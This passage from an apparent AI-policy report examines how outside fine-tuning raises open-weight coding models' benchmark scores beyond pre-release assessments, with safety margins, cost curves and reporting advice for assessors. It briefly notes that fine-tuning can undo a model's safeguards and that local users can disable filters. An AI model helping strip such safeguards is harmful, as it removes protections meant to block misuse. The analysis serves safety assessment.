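$$9{,}216 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, which is about 1% of the threshold of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The real figure would be lower, because processors seldom run at their peak. A developer could raise a model's coding score by 19 points with a run of this size and remain an ordinary user in the eyes of the law. The threshold measures the effort that went into a modification, and in this field a modest effort has often brought a large change in ability.

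The original developer therefore keeps the main responsibility for small modifications and has to foresee them. The code encourages cooperation with downstream modifiers and suggests forecasting trends such as algorithmic efficiency and data availability. Both could help a developer estimate what others will achieve, but neither gives the developer control over what they do.

### Adding a margin to the score

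An assessor who cannot do much training can leave room for it instead. If $S(a)$ is the measured score, $T$ the score that would count as dangerous and $m$ the safety margin, the model passes only if

$$S(a) + m < T$$

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the European code's risk tiers as having built-in safety margins. A framework document on METR's website (August 2025) sets margins according to the level of uncertainty. This is sensible, but it leaves the developer to decide how many points of margin a given uncertainty requires.

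METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 suggests one way to set a margin for later improvements, which is to estimate future gains from past ones. An assessor who tested the June 2023 release would have needed a margin of 8 points to cover METR's best score. An assessor who tested GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions would have needed 33 points.

Gains by outside groups on open-weight models vary just as widely. The margins below are the ones an assessor would have needed to cover each of them:

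| Model and training | Benchmark | Score before | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code, RL by Mehta and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, the same training | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 14.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Arctic-SWE | SWE-bench Verified | 47.4% | 17.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, SWE-smith | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% | 33.4 points |

Suppose an assessor had set the danger level for Terminal-Bench 2.1 at 80%. With a margin of 8 points, Kimi K2.7 Code would have passed at 75.4%, but it scored 82.0% after the training by Mehta and colleagues. The same margin would have been more than enough on SWE-Bench Pro. An assessor therefore cannot reuse a margin set for one benchmark on another, or apply one set for a model thoroughly trained as an agent by its developer to a model with barely any such training.

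OpenAI's comparison with o3 also left a margin for later fine-tuning, although the company did not present it as one. If o3 was well below High, someone outside OpenAI could later have improved considerably on the company's trained model without reaching that level. But OpenAI did not publish its thresholds, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the margin was.

Training the model first and then adding a margin makes better use of the evidence than either measure alone, because the margin has to cover only the gains that the assessor's own training failed to achieve. A harder question is whether any margin can be large enough for a model that people may train indefinitely.

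### Cost, and the chance of doing it badly

Assessors have practical reasons to avoid fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing as unaffordable. Fine-tuning can vary in its data, algorithm, learning rate and length, and a model that seems safe under one combination may not be under another. There is also no standard procedure. Small developers do not have a million dollars to spend on one test, and even OpenAI listed narrow data and simple scaffolds among the reasons it might have missed its model's full ability.

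An assessor's fine-tuning may also elicit less capability than later fine-tuning by others. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to score 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and Ludwig and colleagues reached 62.2% with the same model in 2026. An assessor who had published 20.6% as the worst case would have given false reassurance.

But the alternative in 2024 was to report the untrained model's 7.0%, which was further from the truth. Successful training raises the lower bound, and if training fails or helps only a little, the assessor still has the original score. In the example, it would have been wrong to call 20.6% a worst case, because it was the best result with 491 runs and that year's methods.

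Cost is also a weaker objection for coding than for biology. The tasks, the recorded runs and much of the training software are public, and SERA showed that training can be cheap. Larger models cost more to train, but training only an adapter reduces the expense. The developer also has resources that most outsiders lack, including the original training software and sometimes an unreleased model that can serve as a teacher, such as the precursor of o3 in OpenAI's security experiment.

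An assessor can check their fine-tuning by first reproducing a published gain on an older model. If their training program raises Qwen3-32B from 23% to about 42% with the DeepSWE-Preview recipe, a small gain on a new model is probably due to the model and the data. If it doesn't, the program has a fault that the assessor might otherwise have mistaken for a limit of the new model.

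## Whether the elicitation gap has a bound

A safety margin protects against later training only if the later gains fit inside it. Those gains depend on how much people spend on the model and how good the methods are by then, so the definition of the elicitation gap needs a budget and a date. Let $E(t,B)$ be the set of methods that exist at date $t$ and that someone can apply for at most $B$, counting data, training and the attempts at each task. With $S(e)$ for the score under method $e$ and $S(a)$ for the assessor's score, as before,

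$$\text{gap}(t,B) = \max_{e \in E(t,B)} S(e) - S(a)$$

A larger budget never shrinks the elicitation gap, because nobody has to spend the whole budget. A later date rarely shrinks it, because published data and training programs usually stay available, although a company can withdraw a closed teacher model. Nobody can compute the highest score that fine-tuning could reach, since that would mean trying every method, but the best published score is a lower bound on it.

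### Four meanings of "unbounded"

Someone who calls the gap unbounded could be making any of these claims:

- Ability has no ceiling. Suitable methods could make the same weights arbitrarily capable.
- There is no limit over time. On a fixed budget, the reachable score keeps rising as methods improve.
- There is no limit over spending. On a fixed date, more money always buys a higher score.
- The assessor cannot state a limit at release. One may exist, but nobody has the evidence to put a useful number on it.

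A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so the elicitation gap cannot exceed $100 - S(a)$, where $S(a)$ is the assessed score. For a model assessed at 7.0%, that is 93 points. This bound cannot rule out a model reaching a danger threshold, because any such threshold on the same benchmark lies below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the practical cap is probably lower. A model that solved everything except the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty would score 83.6%. A score near the cap is also weak evidence of how a model would perform on harder work, so assessors would move to a harder benchmark.

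A model of fixed size in a fixed scaffold has a limit to its ability. If the model has 32 billion weights of 16 bits each, there are at most $2^{512{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ ways to set them, and at least one of those settings gets the highest score on any given test. This argument doesn't establish what that score is. It also doesn't apply if the scaffold can grow without limit, because additional tools, attempts and helper models can supply ability that the weights lack.

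### One released model over sixteen months

The best evidence on the other claims comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in late 2024. Several groups have fine-tuned the same weights, so differences between their results cannot come from the starting model.

*SWE-Mirror* (Wang, Zan and colleagues, 2025) took bugs that developers had reported in one project and recreated them in similar projects whose environments already worked. It then trained a model on 12,456 successful runs, about half of them from these new tasks. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected runs on existing task sets, trained a model to imitate them, and then applied RL.

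| Date | Project | Scaffold | Teacher | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Untrained model | OpenHands | | 7.0% |
| December 2024 | SWE-Gym | OpenHands | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% |
| April 2025 | SWE-smith | SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.2% |
| September 2025 | SWE-Mirror | MOpenHands, a multilingual OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| February 2026 | SWE-Master | R2E-Gym | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6, followed by RL | 61.4% |
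| April 2026 | SWE-HERO | OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62.2% |

If an assessor had reported the score of the model without fine-tuning, the elicitation gap would have been at least 13.6 points in December 2024 and at least 55.2 points in April 2026.

The budget varies across the series, with SWE-HERO using several hundred times as many runs as SWE-Gym. The last three projects also extended the model's context from 32,000 to about 128,000 tokens for the test. The table therefore shows how much the score rose as methods improved and budgets grew, but not how much each contributed.

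Progress on Qwen2.5-Coder has slowed. The best score rose by 4.9 points a month between the first two projects, then by 2.4 and then 1.8. The final step of 0.8 points is within the margin of error. The model may be approaching its limit under current methods, or most researchers may have moved on to newer models, so it is not known what another year of serious effort would achieve.

OpenSWE's 62.4% does not belong in the series because Fu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general-purpose model without the extra training on code or following instructions. The score is still close to those of SWE-Master and SWE-HERO, which is weak evidence that current imitation methods bring models of this size and generation to a similar level. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 66.0%.

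Making more attempts at each task raises these scores further. With eight attempts per task, the SWE-Master model solved 76.2% of tasks at least once, and a verifier picked a correct attempt for 70.8%. The verifier is a language model that predicts test results from the patch and the test cases. If these are the benchmark's hidden test cases, as the description suggests, nobody could use the verifier on a new bug, and 70.8% overstates what the system can do in practice. Ludwig and colleagues gained up to 4.5 points by using public verifiers on 32 attempts per task by their 32-billion-parameter model.

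### What another ten points would cost

Several projects measured how the score rises with the amount of training:

| Project and model | What increased | Score | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, 14B | 100 to 3,200 runs | up to about 27% | nearly flat after about 800 runs |
| R2E-Gym, 32B | 100 to 3,200 runs | up to about 34% | still rising, but more slowly |
| SWE-Mirror, 32B | 0 to 4,096 runs | 6.2% to 35.6% | still rising |
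| SWE-Master, 32B | 0 to 60,000 "samples" | 6.2% to 57.8% | nearly flat after 48,000 |
| SWE-ZERO, 14B | 4,000 to 150,000 pull requests | 42.1% to 49.1% | still rising, but more slowly |
| OpenSWE, 32B and 72B | up to about 500 training steps | up to 62.4% and 66.0% | roughly log-linear |

On a log-linear curve, each doubling of the input adds the same number of points. If a doubling adds $b$ points, then gaining $\Delta$ points means multiplying the input by

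$$2^{\Delta/b}$$

Fu and colleagues report that their curves fit this pattern, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97, and show no saturation. But they plotted the score against training steps, not the number of runs. They had about 13,000 runs, used 128 per step and went through the data five times, which comes to about 508 steps. The last points on the curves may therefore show the benefit of repeating the same runs more than that of adding new ones.

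Another of their experiments tests the effect of adding data more directly. Adding runs from SWE-rebench to the OpenSWE runs took the 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4% to 61.4% in SWE-agent and from 59.8% to 60.3% in OpenHands. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 points in SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenHands. So the extra data did little for the smaller model, although higher-quality data might have done more.

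The plateau that Song and colleagues found has a similar problem. They say they trained on about 60,000 samples, but they list only 12,567 runs in the final training set. Five passes over those runs come to 62,835. If they counted each run again on every pass, the plateau after 48,000 samples means that the model gained little from a fourth or fifth pass over the same runs. It doesn't show whether new runs would have helped.

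The SWE-ZERO curve is the most useful one for estimating costs because it counts different pull requests. Going from 4,000 to 150,000 is 5.2 doublings. The score rose by 7.0 points, so

$$b = \frac{49.1 - 42.1}{\log_2(150/4)} \approx 1.34$$

Gaining another 10 points would therefore require about 180 times as much data ($2^{10/1.34}$). That would be 27 million pull requests, whereas Fu and colleagues built OpenSWE from 572,000.

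If each of the million runs behind SWE-ZERO cost 10 cents, the total was $100,000, and another 10 points would cost about $18 million, excluding training. A budget of $1 million, the minimum OpenAI assumed for its adversary, would buy only 4.4 points. These figures are optimistic, because the curve had already begun to flatten after 32,000 pull requests.

Changing the method took much less additional data. When Ludwig and colleagues followed SWE-ZERO with about 13,000 runs in working environments, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 54.5% to 60.8%. By the same formula, gaining those 6.3 points from more SWE-ZERO data would take about 26 times as many pull requests. Further gains from a single method soon require far more data, so a forecast that extends one method's curve will miss the gains from switching to a better one.

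### Testing the argument

The case for an unbounded gap can be set out as follows:

1. People can train a released model for as long as copies exist.
2. Methods improve, so the same money buys a higher score later.
3. On any given date, more money buys a higher score.
4. On release day, nobody knows which methods and budgets the future will bring.
5. Therefore, the assessor cannot put a limit on the gap.

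People can keep training a model, but they may not want to, because interest fades once better models appear. The slowing Qwen2.5-Coder series may be an example.

Good evidence supports the claim that methods improve, but the effect at a fixed budget is smaller than the sixteen-month series suggests. Three of the groups trained the same Qwen2.5-Coder weights by imitation on similar numbers of runs. Wang and colleagues reached 52.2% with 12,456 runs in September 2025. Song and colleagues reached 57.8% with 12,567 in February 2026, before they applied RL. Ludwig and colleagues reached 55.7% with about 13,200 in April 2026, in a test that skipped the SWE-ZERO stage. The two later results are 3.5 to 5.6 points higher than the first, far less than the 41.6 points between SWE-Gym and SWE-HERO. Similar numbers of runs also do not mean similar budgets, because Song and colleagues selected theirs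 from about 35,000 successful runs.

Some improvements require almost no extra resources once the runs exist. Song and colleagues discarded tasks that their teachers always solved or never solved, which raised the score to 57.8%, from 54.2% with randomly chosen successes. Wang and colleagues left the teacher's failed commands in the text but did not train the student to imitate them. This worked better than imitating everything or deleting the failed steps, and the advantage grew with the amount of data.

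Spending more on fine-tuning does seem to raise a model's score, but each further gain costs much more than the last. The most secure claim is that no one can know on release day how far fine-tuning could raise the score, because the teacher models that later prove most useful may not exist yet.

If all four premises are true, the assessor has no sound way on release day to choose a useful limit for the gap, and so cannot justify a margin meant to cover all future training. The premises do not show that the gap will grow past every limit, because a score can rise forever without passing a fixed value. For example, a model that starts at 20.6% and gains 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second, and half as much each year after that will improve every year but never pass 60.6%.

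### Reasons to expect a limit anyway

Rising costs are the most obvious reason to think the elicitation gap has a bound. If each equal gain costs a multiple of the last one, even a rich adversary eventually has to stop. This holds for a fixed date and method, so spending alone is unlikely to produce an enormous gap.

The price of a given score falls over time, however. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, started from 32,161 successful runs that Nebius AI had published and kept only 10% of them. They scored each run on whether the agent:

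- looked at the code before editing and tested it afterwards
- made few failed tool calls
- avoided repeating the same call
- avoided looking up the fix in the project's history
- changed no more files and lines than the official fix.

They then kept the best runs from each group of similar issues. A language model divided these runs into segments and graded every segment from 0 to 10. The student read the whole run but learned to imitate only the segments with good grades.

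Training on this selection beat training on all 32,161 runs for three base models on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, with relative improvements of up to 24.2% and 12.2% respectively. It also beat training on a random 10% of the runs, so the benefit did not come just from using less data. The selection saves money only on training, because someone first had to produce the full set and the grading also needs a language model. But the full set is public and others can use it for free, so one person's budget does not limit what a community can achieve if its members publish their work.

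Small models may also run out of capacity. Jain and colleagues thought this was probably why their 14-billion-parameter model levelled off, finishing at 26.8%, while the larger one kept improving. A year later, Ludwig and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family to 60.8%. The early plateau was therefore due to the data and methods, and a plateau near 62% today could have the same cause.

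Model size still matters, but the number of weights alone is little help to an assessor setting a limit. Song and colleagues reached 33.4% using the same approach on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 61.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But Arctic-SWE reached 65.0% with a newer 4-billion-parameter model that already scored 47.4% before outside training.

Newer teacher models also explain part of the gains. If a student cannot far exceed its teacher, the best available teacher limits what imitation can achieve. This bound is of limited use because teachers keep improving and RL doesn't need a teacher.

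Better teachers also cannot explain the whole rise. In the OpenHands family of scaffolds, Claude 4 Sonnet, the stronger of SWE-Mirror's two teachers, scored 70.4%, and SWE-HERO's teacher scored 69.6%. Yet the SWE-HERO student scored ten points higher than the SWE-Mirror student. SWE-HERO's much larger training set probably accounts for much of the difference.

### The best alternative

At some point, it makes more sense to download a better model than to keep training an old one. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Qwen3.6 27B solves 76.2% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. It is slightly smaller than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but without any training by outsiders it beats the best published single-attempt result from those weights by 14 points. Someone with a large enough budget could also train a new model from scratch.

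This limits what a release contributes, even if the elicitation gap itself keeps growing. Let $A(t,B)$ be the best score that someone could reach at date $t$ with budget $B$ without the released weights. The release then adds

$$\max\left(0,\; \max_{e \in E(t,B)} S(e) - A(t,B)\right)$$

With the methods published so far, this is zero for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 2026. Someone assessing whether the model's release still adds to the risk therefore has little reason to worry about further training. How much the old model could still improve doesn't matter to people choosing a coding agent.

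The argument is weaker for the best open-weight model on its release day, because nobody can yet download a better one. Such a model contributes most before a rival overtakes it, which can happen soon. Mehta and colleagues raised Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, to 43.4% on DeepSWE. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* lists Qwen3.8 27B at 44.8%, with a margin of error of about four points. The scaffolds differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

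The alternative may also be another open-weight model, in which case the danger remains but comes from a different release. Wallace and colleagues warned that if every developer justifies releasing its model by pointing to another developer's, a series of releases can still reach a dangerous level.

Closed models carry a different kind of risk from open-weight ones, even if they score higher. Casper and colleagues point out that a company selling access can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and block harmful requests. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can switch off any filter that came with it. Comparing scores alone therefore understates what an open-weight release adds for someone a company would refuse to serve.

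### Stating a limit in compute or money

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed another way to describe such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's original training compute to improve its score as much as a later enhancement does. If an enhancement improves the score as much as training with five times the compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

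Jain and colleagues' measurements provide a rough example. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 1.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the 32-billion-parameter version 7.0%. Fine-tuning on the SWE-Gym runs raised the smaller model's score to 10.6%. If Alibaba trained both models on the same amount of text, the larger one took more than four times the compute, so the fine-tuning had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 4.

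An assessor could state a margin as a multiple of training compute, for instance by saying that a model would stay below the danger level even after an enhancement equivalent to 20 times its training compute. This would make it easier to compare benchmarks where a point means different things, and would help a developer who already forecasts how ability grows with compute.

The unit works badly when the original models can barely operate the scaffold. The untrained score rose by 5.2 points between the two sizes, or about 2.4 points per doubling of compute. If that trend stayed linear, matching SWE-HERO's 62.2% would take more than 20 further doublings, or millions of times more compute. That estimate is not credible. The larger model failed partly because of behaviors that training on a few hundred good runs could change, so its low score was a poor guide to how much more compute would help.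 Even a sound estimate covers only known enhancements, so it cannot bound the gains from later ones.

Another option is to state the price of reaching a given score $s$:

$$B^*(s,t) = \min\left\{B : \max_{e \in E(t,B)} S(e) \ge s\right\}$$

Developers can try to make this fine-tuning more expensive before they release a model. They can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that people would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning. They can also use tamper-resistant training, which aims to make later fine-tuning less effective. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so these methods can at best make retraining too expensive to be worthwhile.

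Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one of them, it took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering works less well against simple tendencies such as toxic language, and one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

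These methods offer little help with coding agents. A developer who removed software engineering from the training data would remove much of the reason to use the model. Coding agents improve by training on ordinary code repairs, and there is no obvious way to make a model good at learning those but bad at learning the engineering side of AI research. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem, the overlap between attacking and defending computer systems, as open.

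A cost estimate also needs a date, because it reflects only the methods tried so far. If an assessor reports that reaching 60% costs at least $1 million, a better selection of runs or a new public dataset could lower that figure within months.

### What an assessor could report

An assessor can still make a useful claim by giving the score for a stated budget and date. In December 2024, an assessor could have reported that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 successful runs raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 20.6% with one attempt per task, and to 32.0% when a verifier chose among 16 attempts. The assessor would also have named the scaffold, the teacher models and the total cost, and described both scores as lower bounds on what others might achieve.

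Results at several budgets would be more informative than a single result. If an assessor trained the model for $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, readers could see whether the score was still rising and estimate what $1 million would add. The estimate would apply only to the methods tried, but it would cover an adversary who uses those methods with more money. The assessor should vary the amount of new data as well as the number of passes over it, since the two can affect the score differently.

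The report should also say when it expires. If the model's best score is $m$ points below the danger level and scores on similar models are rising by $r$ points a month, the assessor should test again within

$$\frac{m}{r} \text{ months}$$

With a 10-point margin, the model would need a new test after two months if scores rose as fast as they did between SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, or after five months at the pace between SWE-Mirror and SWE-Master. The European code's 12-month maximum for reviewing a safety framework would have been too long for this model, because its best published score rose from 20.6% to at least 52.2% in the year after SWE-Gym.

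Because progress comes in jumps, some events should prompt an earlier test, such as the release of a much stronger open-weight teacher, a large new set of public runs, or a training method that adds more than a stated number of points to a comparable model's score. The assessor can reduce the work by starting each test from the best public recipe instead of developing a new one.

People who defend against misuse can still use tests run after the release to learn what to prepare for, and the results can inform the decision about the next release. The scheduled tests can stop once a freely available model performs better at the same cost, provided somebody is assessing that model.
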